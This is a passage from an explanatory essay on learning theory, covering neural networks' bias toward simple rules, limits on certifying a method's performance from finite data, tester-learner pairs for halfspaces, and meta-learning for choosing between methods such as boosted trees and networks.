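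### Convolutional networks on tables

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a network's bias carries over to data it wasn't designed for by applying convolutional networks to tables. These networks combine neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table usually have no special relationship. The researchers turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, padded with zeros. The tasks included predicting clicks and airline delays.

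They then applied the guarantee for weighted rules, giving each rule a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so that a rule with a shorter description gets a tighter limit on its risk. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 rows, the risk is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error. They report that the limit came close to the error on test data, and conclude that a preference for simplicity almost entirely explains why the networks generalised.

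That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The networks were simple partly because training could move their weights in only a limited number of directions. The experiment shows that simple networks can do well on these tables, but not that ordinary training would have found them. Networks can also do well without being the best choice. In experiments by Alexander and colleagues, boosted trees did better than a convolutional network on a table of DNA sequences, even after reordering had put related columns side by side.

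Goldblum and colleagues' broader aim is to show that a single learner can replace human judgement about which method to use. They argue, among other things, that cross-validation could choose among 100 million models with little overfitting. With 20,000 validation examples, their formula puts the gap between validation error and true error below 2.4 percentage points with 99% probability (they print 3.4). The formula doesn't require real data to share any structure. It holds even for coin-toss labels, where validation would correctly show that the chosen model is no better than guessing.

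They also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a much larger one, ViT-B/16, by taking a weighted average of their outputs. They penalised the larger network's weight in this average so that it contributes only as much as is needed to fit the data.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

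ImageNet contains far more photographs than the other two datasets. The combination matched the better network on two of the three datasets and fell about three points short on CIFAR-100. This shows that one learner can handle both small and large datasets, but the result is little evidence of whether it can handle different kinds of data, because all three datasets consist of photographs.

### What networks favour before training

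If neural networks are biased towards simple rules, the bias should be present before training. Goldblum and colleagues first tested GPT-3, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. They listed number sequences that short formulas produce, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. But GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text.

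Their test of untrained models avoids that problem. They generated a million ten-bit strings with GPT-2, an earlier language model, giving it new random weights each time. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest unit that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Low-complexity strings came up exponentially more often than high-complexity ones.

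For strings of 100 bits, though, the average complexity was almost the same for untrained GPT-2 (98.00) as for coin tosses (98.36), while trained versions averaged between 46 and 61. The difference of 0.36 is certainly real, because it comes from 100,000 strings, but it would also appear if one string in 270 were a single repeated bit and all the others were as irregular as coin tosses. The untrained model's bias is strong for the simplest strings and may be negligible for the rest.

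Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions and measured the effect on accuracy. They studied functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity by how well its string compresses, using a method related to the one in zip files. Then they drew 100 million sets of random weights for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function the untrained network computed with each set.

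With the usual starting weights, the probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If the probability halved only once every two bits, functions 20 bits more complex would together be about a thousand times more likely, and nearly every function the network computed would be complex.

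To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function, and raised the spread of the starting weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but that wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 different sets of starting weights:

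- On simple targets, the version with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes. It typically settled on a rule more complex than the target, while the other version usually found one simpler than the target.
- On very complex targets, both versions did badly.
- A learner that picked evenly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

This is the best evidence that the bias itself causes the good results, since the two versions have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights. Networks trained on real images, either 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, also made more mistakes as the spread of the starting weights increased. When Mingard and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the stronger bias shrank.

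### How much training adds

Mingard and colleagues argue that gradient descent finds roughly the same rules as drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. If so, the bias comes from the network's design, and gradient descent is just a fast way to find weights that fit. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using networks with about 76,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Because random draws would almost never fit the data, they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training images perfectly, next to the test accuracy of a network trained by gradient descent.

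| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. A network with random weights that happen to fit 600 digits therefore achieves most of the gain over guessing without gradient descent, but one that fits only 30 digits achieves well under half. So both the design and the training contribute, and training matters more when data are scarce. Pakman and colleagues point out that networks with only two possible values per weight differ from the ones people normally use.

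The evidence is more indirect for the largest current systems. Ebtekar and colleagues review it and call it preliminary. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings compute something a much narrower network could compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs but aren't the same thing, and nobody knows whether the same holds for short programs in general. Arthur Jacot (2026) connects the size of the weights in one type of network to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job, but it isn't clear that training keeps the weights small in the required sense.

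Some researchers have also argued that large language models, when they learn a task from examples in their input, behave much like Solomonoff induction, the weighted mixture of all programs. Since these models have trained on most of the text people have written, this behaviour can't show what bias they started with. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how close an untrained network comes to a universal preference for short programs.

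### Tasks that need a different bias

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for datasets on which the bias does harm. Earlier work had traced much of the bias to the ReLU, a function used in most networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. They replaced the ReLU with a curve drawn through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to lower the error on held-out data. Each training run used new starting weights and a new split of the data, which kept the curve from suiting only one network.

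On four standard image collections, the best curves scored about the same as the ReLU. When the search started from the ReLU, it ended very close to the GeLU, a smoothed version already in wide use. These results are also a control, showing that the extra search doesn't raise accuracy on every task.

They then changed only the form of the answer. Instead of choosing among ten classes, the network had to output the class number itself, such as 7 for a picture of a 7. Accuracy fell, and now the learned curves clearly beat the ReLU. A 4 and a 5 are close as numbers but not as pictures, so the network needs a rule with sharp jumps. Whether a dataset suits a network's bias can therefore depend on the form of its labels.

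Other results point the same way:

- On 16 real tables, networks with ReLUs generally did worse than boosted trees, and learned curves closed the gap. Some tables were best served by simple rules and others by complex ones.
- On 22 small arithmetic and algebraic tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. A single curve learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5%.
- On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, both halves predicted the label during training. The ReLU network relied only on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, it did no better than guessing.

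The arithmetic tasks are the hardest to reconcile with Goldblum and colleagues' view. One of them is to add two numbers, starting again from 0 after reaching 27. This takes a single line of code, so by Kolmogorov complexity it is about as simple as a rule can be, yet networks using the learned curve reached high accuracy on it about ten times sooner than networks using the ReLU. The parity functions that Abbe and colleagues studied are also easy to write down and hard for gradient descent to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains that a parity of k inputs is hard because it doesn't break down into simpler parts that a network could learn first. It also cites work showing that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are so strongly biased towards simple functions that one can build noisy datasets on which they fail to learn.

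Teney and colleagues still think the bias works very well on average. They conclude that it isn't best for every task.

### Simple in which language?

These studies define "simple" differently. Mingard and colleagues measure how well a string of outputs compresses. Goldblum and colleagues variously use the length of a formula, the length of a repeating unit, and the size of a compressed network. Teney and colleagues measure how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. Addition that wraps around at 27 has a short formula, but it is complex by Teney and colleagues' measure because the answer drops from 26 to 0. The rules that ReLU networks learn easily seem to be mostly smooth ones, and a smooth rule can require a long program.

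Any set of preferences among rules defines some notion of simplicity. The claim that networks favour simple rules and that data follow them is therefore informative only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity without looking at what networks learn. Mingard and colleagues did this by using an existing compression method.

Sterkenburg accepts that their finding is interesting and possibly significant, but objects to their suggestion that this compression method stands in for a universal measure of simplicity. On this view, they have identified one bias of one kind of network, and the next step is to find out which data it suits. Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues a similar question: "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They add that arguing from networks' success so far is itself inductive, so the example of the ten kitchens applies to that argument too.

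### Which datasets people publish

Somebody chose to collect, label and share every dataset in these experiments, and people seldom publish a benchmark on which every method does as badly as guessing. Suppose that the columns predict the label in only 100 of every 1,000 tables people could assemble. If 90 of those 100 get published, and only 10 of the other 900, then 90% of published tables have compressible labels, against 10% of all tables. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for every dataset, and the experiments can't measure how large this selection effect is.

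Teney and colleagues argue that researchers also selected the networks, arriving at today's designs by trial and error, largely by improving scores on image tasks, so it is no accident that ReLUs suit images. If so, networks match benchmarks partly because researchers fitted them to benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also helped on the functions of seven inputs, which nobody had used to design networks. However, Mingard and colleagues chose those functions to be simple.

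The selection of datasets may not matter to a practitioner. The phone company also chose its columns because someone thought they were related to customers leaving, so its table probably resembles the published ones in that respect. The selection matters more for Mingard and colleagues' suggestion, at the end of their paper, that networks succeed because they match the structure of nature.

### An experiment that would settle it

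To test whether real datasets share a structure that suits neural networks, researchers would need datasets that nobody had chosen for being learnable. They could take a list compiled for another purpose, such as every table that a national statistics office holds, and randomly draw a few hundred tables and a column to predict in each. They would choose a measure of simplicity before training anything. They would then train networks that differ only in the strength of their bias, using the starting weights of Mingard and colleagues or the learned curves of Teney and colleagues, and compare them with boosted trees.

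If the same strong bias towards simplicity ranked at or near the top on nine tables in ten, it would be reasonable to choose it for the next table from that office before seeing any data. If the best strength varied from table to table, as it did on the 16 tables of Teney and colleagues, real data would still be far from random, but their common structure would be too weak to guide the choice of method. If the strong bias won on published benchmarks but not on the random draw, selection would probably explain much of the evidence so far.

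## What a finite sample can certify

Experiments on many tables could show which methods usually do well, but they can't prove anything about the phone company's own table. The company can use its own rows to prove a lot about a rule it has already trained, but surprisingly little about the method that produced the rule.

### One trained rule

Suppose the company has trained a network and set aside some rows that played no part in the training. Each of these rows is a fresh draw, so the network's mistakes on them come up like heads on a biased coin whose bias is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the fact that a heavily biased coin varies less than a fair one. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a sharper bound. If a rule is wrong on a share q of n held-out rows, then with probability at least 1 − δ its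 risk p satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(2/δ) / n.

When a rule makes mistakes on 8% of 10,000 rows and δ = 5%, this bound puts the risk between 7.3% and 8.8%, where Hoeffding's inequality gave 6.6% to 9.4%. A rule that makes no mistakes needs fewer rows to certify a low risk. If its risk were 1% or more, it would get 300 rows right less than 5% of the time, so 300 correct answers out of 300 certify a risk below 1% at δ = 5%.

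The bound holds regardless of how the rule was found or what the target function is. This is compatible with the no free lunch theorems because the bound can show that a rule performs badly. On coin-toss labels, it would prove that the network is useless. The bound is also available only after training, once the held-out labels are known.

### The method behind the rule

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) points out that training a method once and testing the result on held-out rows gives evidence about one trained rule, though researchers often report it as evidence that the method "performs well on this problem." The method's risk is an average over all the training sets of a given size that the source could supply, and over any random choices in the training. Suppose a method returns a perfect rule from half of all training sets and a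 rule that is always wrong from the other half. Its risk is 50%. A company that happened to get the perfect rule can certify it and use it, but when it retrains next year on new rows from the same source, it has an even chance of getting the rule that is always wrong.

Luo and Barber study black-box tests, which may run the method as often as they like, on real or invented data, and may inspect the rules it returns, but may not look at how the method works. They require that, whatever the method and the source, the test certifies a method that doesn't deserve it with probability at most α. They then ask how often such a test can certify a method that does deserve it, which statisticians call the test's power. If there are infinitely many possible rows, the power is at most

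α × ((M − R) / (M − τ))^(N/n),

where R is the method's risk with n training rows, τ is the threshold that the test has to show it beats, N is the number of rows available, and M is the highest risk that any rule could have on the source. (The exact formula has a small correction to τ that vanishes as N grows.)

Take the most favourable case, a method that never makes a mistake. Let there be two labels, fully determined by the inputs, so that M = 1, and let the threshold be chance, τ = 1/2. With α = 5%, the power is at most 5% × 2^(N/n). An argument of the kind that Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, devised for a related question shows where this comes from:

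1. Pick a row that the source never produces and the test never tries. There is always one, because there are infinitely many possible rows.
2. Change the source so that it produces this "poison" row just often enough to appear in half of all training sets. For 10,000 training rows, that is about once in 14,400 draws.
3. Change the method so that it returns an always-wrong rule whenever its training data contain the poison row. Its risk is now 1/2, so a valid test may certify it at most 5% of the time.
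4. The company's N rows contain no poison with probability 2^(−N/n). In that case the test gets exactly the results it would have got from the flawless method. So 2^(−N/n) times the power can't exceed 5%.

A simple test comes close to this limit. It splits the data into separate batches of n + 1 rows, trains the method on n rows of each batch, and checks the resulting rule on the remaining row.

| Separate batches | Chance that a method with 50% risk makes no mistake | Chance that the test certifies a flawless method |
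|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 80% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 100% |

With one batch, a method at chance level gets its single test row right half the time. To keep false certificates down to 5%, the test can issue a certificate for only a random tenth of correct answers. A method at chance level gets five answers in a row right less than 5% of the time, so the test can always issue a certificate after five correct answers in a row.

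Adding test rows to each batch would measure each trained rule more precisely, but it wouldn't show how well the method would do with another training set. The limit also holds for tests that use cross-validation, resampling or simulated data. With 10,000 rows, the company can certify that a flawless method beats chance when trained on 1,999 rows, but for 8,000 training rows the power is at most 12%. A smaller training size makes the test easier but usually makes the method worse. Certifying a risk below 10% is harder than certifying that the method beats chance, and takes 29 batches even for a flawless method.

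Comparing two methods is as hard as evaluating one. Luo and Barber show that a pair of methods can be treated as a single method whose loss depends on which of the two did better, so the same argument applies. A benchmark that trains two methods once on a table can prove which trained rule is better on that source, but not which method is better. If errors can be arbitrarily large, as when the company predicts an amount of money and uses squared error, no black-box test of a method has power above α, however much data there is.

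Despite these results, it can still be reasonable to expect a method with good cross-validation scores to do well again, because nobody suspects that a method like boosted trees contains a poison row. The results show that this expectation rests on something other than the scores, such as knowledge of how the method works. They don't affect the guarantee that favours cross-validation over its opposite, because that guarantee compares the selected method with the other candidates and doesn't certify any method's risk.

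### Assuming that the method is stable

A method is stable if removing one row from its training data rarely changes its predictions much. Luo and Barber prove that assuming stability does not change the limit unless the stability is extreme, even though stable methods tend to generalise and stability might seem to rule out a poison row.

The poisoned method is quite stable. Removing a row matters only if it is the one poison row in the training set, and with 10,000 rows the chance of that is about one in 29,000. For losses between 0 and 1, assuming stability leaves the limit unchanged if the assumption allows the loss on a new case to change by 2/n on average, which is one in 5,000 here. If the average change is β, the risk of a single trained rule differs from the risk of the method by at most 2nβ on average. With β at one in two million, that is one percentage point, so the held-out certificate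 for one rule nearly certifies the method too. But a method this stable returns almost equally good rules from every training set, so the risk of one rule hardly differed from the risk of the method to begin with.

The company can't reliably confirm stability with a black-box test either. Suppose it wants to show that removing a row from a training set as large as all its labelled data noticeably changes a prediction at most 10% of the time. Kim and Barber prove that a test with at most a 5% chance of wrongly confirming this has at most a 5.6% chance of confirming it for a method whose predictions never change. Knowing that the method returns only very simple rules, even constants, hardly helps, because the method could still be arbitrarily complicated.

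This proof needs infinitely many possible rows. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends it to finite tables and limited computing. A table with 30 yes/no columns has about a billion possible inputs. If the test can do 10,000 training runs on 10,000 rows each, its power rises from 5.6% to at most 6.1%. Only a search through a large part of all possible inputs would remove the limit.

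Mathematicians can avoid the problem by proving stability from how a method works, as they have for ridge regression and nearest-neighbour methods. Bagging, which averages many rules trained on resampled data, makes other methods more stable.

### Certificates from the training rows

Held-out rows can't be used for training, which is costly when data are scarce. PAC-Bayes bounds certify a rule using the rows it was trained on. They apply to a random mixture of rules: to make a prediction, the company draws a rule from a probability distribution Q and uses that. Before seeing the data, it must fix another distribution, the prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

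q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here q is the average training error of rules drawn from Q, p is their average risk, and m is the number of training rows. KL(Q, P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from P. With 50,000 rows, δ = 5% and a training error of 3%, a divergence of 5,000 gives a risk of at most 17%. A divergence of 50,000 raises that limit to 69%, which is useless for two labels because random guessing has a risk of 50%.

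Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with millions of weights on a two-class version of a collection of handwritten digits. They then searched for a wide bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights in which most networks were still accurate. If many nearby settings work equally well, the data don't have to determine the weights precisely, and the divergence stays small. Their bounds on the error lay between 16% and 22%, while the error on held-out rows was about 3%. The bounds were the first useful guarantees of this kind for networks with far more weights than training examples.

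According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. One way to get tight bounds is to choose the prior using part of the data. But the prior has to be independent of the rows used to compute the certificate, so those rows become a kind of held-out set.

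Like the bound for weighted rules, this one is valid whatever prior the company picks, but it is informative only if that prior gives enough weight to rules that fit the data, so it doesn't contradict the no free lunch theorems. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to every function on a large set of inputs, and the training data contain m different inputs with two possible labels. Only one function in 2ᵐ fits them all, so moving all the weight onto the functions that fit gives a divergence of m ln 2. For 10,000 rows, the bound on the risk is then 50.1%, even though the training error is zero. With a better prior the bound can be much lower, but only on sources that suit the prior. If the labels are coin tosses, any bound well below 50% would be false, so the company would get one at most 5% of the time.

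### Learners that check their own assumptions

If held-out rows show a risk of 20%, the company will want to know whether a better rule of the same type exists. One type is the halfspace, a rule that adds up the weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Given enough rows from any source, the halfspace with the fewest training mistakes ends up nearly as accurate as the best one. But when no halfspace fits perfectly, every known method for finding a nearly best one on an arbitrary source takes time exponential in the number of columns d. Much faster learners exist for inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the columns are independent and bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1, but their guarantees don't cover other inputs.

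Testing whether the inputs are Gaussian looks like the obvious solution, but no finite sample can do it. A source that picks at random from a fixed list of a trillion points, originally drawn from a Gaussian, produces samples that look the same. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, propose testing only what the learner needs. They join a test and a learner into a tester-learner pair, with two requirements:

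- Whatever the source, it is unlikely that the data pass the test and the learner then returns a rule more than ε worse than the best in the class.
- If the inputs do have the assumed distribution, the data probably pass the test. Otherwise a test that rejects everything would qualify.

For halfspaces, the test compares moments, which are averages of products of column values. In a standard Gaussian, the average of x₁ is 0, the average of x₁² is 1, the average of x₁x₂ is 0 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3. The test discards rows with extremely large values, estimates all moments up to some degree and checks that they are close to the Gaussian ones. Non-Gaussian data can also pass. For example, a column that takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 matches the Gaussian moments up to degree five.

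The learner then fits a polynomial to the labels and applies a cutoff to its output to get yes-or-no predictions. This works because a polynomial can approximate a halfspace closely except near the threshold, where the halfspace jumps, and far away, where the polynomial grows large. Gaussian data have few rows in either region, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main step is to prove that matching moments are enough to ensure this. If some halfspace does well on data that pass the test, some polynomial does nearly as well, and the learner can find one efficiently.

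Their pair takes about d^(1/ε⁴) time, ignoring slower-growing factors in the exponent, compared with d^(1/ε²) for the best learner that assumes Gaussian inputs. Later work reduced the pair's time to d^(1/ε²) too. For a fixed ε, this time grows as a power of the number of columns, d, rather than exponentially. But with 30 columns and ε = 0.1, it is 30^100, or about 10^148 steps, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

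Some assumptions are much harder to check than to use. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and a rule can label everything inside such a set "yes". When the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, a known learner handles these rules in about d^(√d/ε⁴) time, where ε sets the accuracy. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any learner paired with a tester for the Gaussian assumption needs time exponential in d.

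If the data are drawn from a long enough fixed list of random Gaussian points, a sample of reasonable size contains no repeats, so the test can't tell it from an ordinary Gaussian sample and must accept it. In many dimensions, these points all lie near the surface of a sphere and none lies in the convex hull of the others, so a convex set can contain any selection of them and exclude the rest. If coin tosses decide the labels, some convex set makes no mistakes, but a learner that has seen only a small part of the list can do no better than guess on the remainder. The textbook no free lunch theorem describes the same situation, but here the data look Gaussian. This problem doesn't arise for halfspaces, because they can't label so many points in every possible way.

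Researchers have since looked for other assumptions that a tester-learner pair can check. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers assumptions about the labels as well as the inputs. Massart noise flips each label with a probability that may vary by input but stays below some limit under 1/2. If the data pass the test, the learner returns a rule and a certificate that the rule's error is nearly the lowest possible.

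In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026), Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto give a more general account of what such tests have to check. They take a class of yes/no rules and compare two distributions by the largest difference in how often any one rule outputs yes. For 100 yes/no columns, checking that all combinations are equally likely takes at least on the order of 10^15 rows. Checking only that no halfspace can distinguish the data from that uniform distribution, to within ε, takes a number of rows proportional to the VC dimension, here 101, divided by ε². For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 rows. They prove that every tester-learner pair contains a test of this kind, and that such a test yields a pair if the learner can also get the labels of inputs it chooses.

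### Does any rule in the class fit?

Before training, the company might prefer to check whether any halfspace fits its data. If none does, it could move on to another class without paying for the training. The simplest test collects rows and checks whether some halfspace gets all of them right. *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto et al., 2026) proves that, with no assumption about the source, no test of random rows can work with substantially fewer. The number of rows grows like d/ε, the same as for learning the halfspace itself, where ε is now the error above which the test has to reject.

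The proof hides the label in the input. Each row starts with random columns of +1 and −1. A secret key gives each of these columns a weight, and the last few columns encode, in binary, the weighted sum rounded down plus the label. Suppose the weights are 3.2 and 5.7, and a row starts with +1 and −1. The weighted sum is −2.5, which rounds down to −3, so the last columns encode −2 if the label is +1 and −4 if it is −1. Someone who knows the key subtracts the weighted sum and gets +0.5 or −1.5, whose sign is the label. This calculation is a halfspace, so a halfspace can predict every label correctly. Without the key, and with far fewer rows than columns, the labels look like coin tosses. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this construction, with some corrections from Chen and colleagues.

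*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, applies the idea behind tester-learner pairs to this problem. A test may accept, reject or abstain. It may abstain only if the source lacks the assumed distribution, and any other answer must be trustworthy on every source. For rules that join yes/no conditions with "and", the number of random rows needed grows like the logarithm of d, as it does when the assumption is taken for granted. A test with no assumption needs close to d rows.

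Halfspaces fall in between. Under an assumed Gaussian distribution, a test needs about √d random rows. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, prove that a test with trustworthy answers needs at least about d^(2/3). With d = 1,000 columns, √d is about 32 and d^(2/3) is 100. They also found a test that uses about d^(2/3) labels, but it has to choose which inputs get labeled, and the phone company can't ask whether an invented customer would leave. Even allowing the variance to differ slightly between directions raises the number of rows needed from √d to at least d^(2/3).

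Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, estimate how well the best linear rule could do, from too few rows to find that rule. Suppose the columns are uncorrelated, and every column and the label have mean 0 and variance 1. For two rows with inputs xᵢ and xⱼ and labels yᵢ and yⱼ, compute

yᵢ × yⱼ × (sum over all columns of xᵢ times xⱼ).

For each pair of different rows, take the product of the two labels and the inner product of the two rows' inputs. The average of these products over all pairs estimates the share of the label's variance that the best linear rule explains. If the inputs carry no information about the label, the products cancel out. If a linear rule works, rows with similar labels tend to have inputs that point in similar directions, and the average is positive. Each product is very noisy, but n rows make about n²/2 pairs, so with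 d columns the typical error is about √(2d)/n when the labels are pure noise. With 20,000 columns and 2,000 rows, that error is 0.1, while learning the rule itself takes on the order of 20,000 rows.

Kong and Valiant suggest two uses. Medical researchers with a few hundred patients could estimate whether collecting more genetic data is worth the money. A data seller could give a buyer a sample too small to train on but large enough for the buyer to estimate what the full set is worth.

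The estimate works for any relation between inputs and labels, as long as extreme values aren't too common and the correlations between the columns are known. If the correlations are unknown, it still works under further conditions, with a smaller saving in rows. Without any conditions, Kong and Valiant prove that no method can distinguish perfectly linear labels from pure noise using fewer than some fixed fraction of d rows. For yes/no labels, they assume Gaussian inputs, a particular formula for the label probabilities and two equally common classes. Customer data from a phone company that loses 8% of its customers a year doesn't meet the last condition. The method also covers only linear rules, including linear combinations of features fixed in advance, so it can't estimate what a network could achieve by learning its own features.

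### The same source

Every certificate in this section assumes that future cases come from the same source as the rows already collected. The company can check part of this assumption by comparing the inputs of this year's customers with last year's before anyone knows who will leave. In 2024, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan turned such a comparison into a tester-learner pair. Their learner gets labelled rows from the old source and unlabelled rows from the new one, and if the data pass the test, its rule is accurate on the new source too. This guarantee still assumes that a single rule in the class is accurate on both sources.

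Unlabelled rows can't confirm that assumption. If a competitor launches a cheaper contract, customers with the same age, bill and contract type as before may start to leave, and no test of the inputs would detect the change. The company can only work out how much damage a change of a given size could do. If no event involving inputs and labels is more than 5 percentage points likelier under next year's source than under last year's, the certified limit rises from 8.8% to at most 13.8%. The 5 points have to come from someone's judgement of the market, since the rows that could confirm that figure don't exist yet.

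## Do measurements of a dataset predict which method wins?

A phone company that can't prove a learning method suits its data could still save a lot of computing if a few measurements of the data predicted which method would do best. Researchers have looked for such measurements for about fifty years.

### Aftershocks

Large earthquakes set off smaller ones nearby. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) divided the ground around 118 large earthquakes into cubes with 5-kilometre sides and trained a network to predict which cubes would have an aftershock within a year. The 12 inputs for each cube were the absolute values of the six components of the change in stress and the negatives of those values. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 weights in total.

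They scored the network by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without. Guessing gives 0.5. On earthquakes left out of the training data, the network reached 0.849, and the classic stress criterion that seismologists use reached 0.583.

A year later, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got 0.85 from a single unit with two adjustable numbers. Its only input was the sum of the absolute stress components. They then replaced the calculated stress with two measured quantities, the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d (how far the two sides of the fault moved), both in metres. This gave an AUC of 0.86:

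score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

For a slip of one metre, a cube 5 kilometres away scores 0.83 and one 50 kilometres away scores 0.33. These scores rank the cubes but overstate how often aftershocks occur, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks.

The 2018 paper already contained most of this result. One of its figures shows an AUC of 0.847 for each of two single stress quantities, almost the same as the network's. The same research group had also published AUCs of about 0.85 for such quantities in 2017. A held-out test could show that the network predicted well, but only a comparison with a simpler method could show that the network was unnecessary.

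Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, argues that the form of the data was a reason to use a simpler method. Two hidden layers are enough for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. The aftershock data were an ordinary table with 12 inputs, and Mignan recommends simpler methods for such tables. This recommendation is too strong as a general rule, since neural networks beat both boosted trees and TabPFN on a third of the tables that Jiang and colleagues tested. Seismologists had a better reason to expect a simple formula to work, because they already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture. Distance wasn't among the table's columns.

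### Algorithm selection

John Rice described the general problem in 1976. Given a set of problems, measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance, the task is to find a rule that uses a problem's features to choose an algorithm and maximizes performance.

Meta-learning treats this as a supervised learning problem in which every example is a whole dataset. According to *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025), such a system has three parts:

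- The inputs are "meta-features", which are measurements of a dataset such as its number of rows or how evenly its classes are spread.
- The label, or "meta-target", is the method that won on that dataset, or the score that each method got.
- The "meta-learner" is any ordinary learning method trained on these examples.

To choose between boosted trees and a network, for instance, one can train the meta-learner to predict the difference between their errors from the meta-features. The phone company then computes the meta-features of its own table and uses the method with the lower predicted error.

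Examples are scarce because each dataset supplies only one, even if it took days to collect and test. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) cites a 2009 observation that much of the field's knowledge came from only about 100 datasets. The forecast also assumes that the next dataset will resemble the earlier ones, an assumption that is unavoidable, as the example of the ten kitchens and their recipes showed.

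A selector is useful only if it beats always using the method with the best overall record. Its score can be no higher than that of choosing the best method every time with hindsight. *Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems via Meta-Learning on Algorithm Characteristics* (2025) reports both scores for programs that suggest products or films to users. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the items a user wants appear near the top of a list of ten.

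| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single best algorithm for each dataset | 0.131 |
| Selector that knows the user's characteristics | 0.135 |
| Selector that also knows the algorithms' characteristics | 0.147 |
| Best algorithm for every user, with hindsight | 0.282 |

The two selectors closed about 3% and 11% of the gap between the fixed policy and the best choice in hindsight. The simpler one picked the best algorithm for only 20% of users. Part of the gap is probably luck that no selector could exploit, because with few items per user, some algorithm will come out ahead by chance.

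### Boosted trees against neural networks

Tables are the best place to test these forecasts because several kinds of method regularly win on them. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared trees and neural networks on 45 medium-sized tables and found that trees did better. They attributed this to properties of the data. For example, useless columns hurt networks more, and networks tend to smooth over sudden jumps in the target function.

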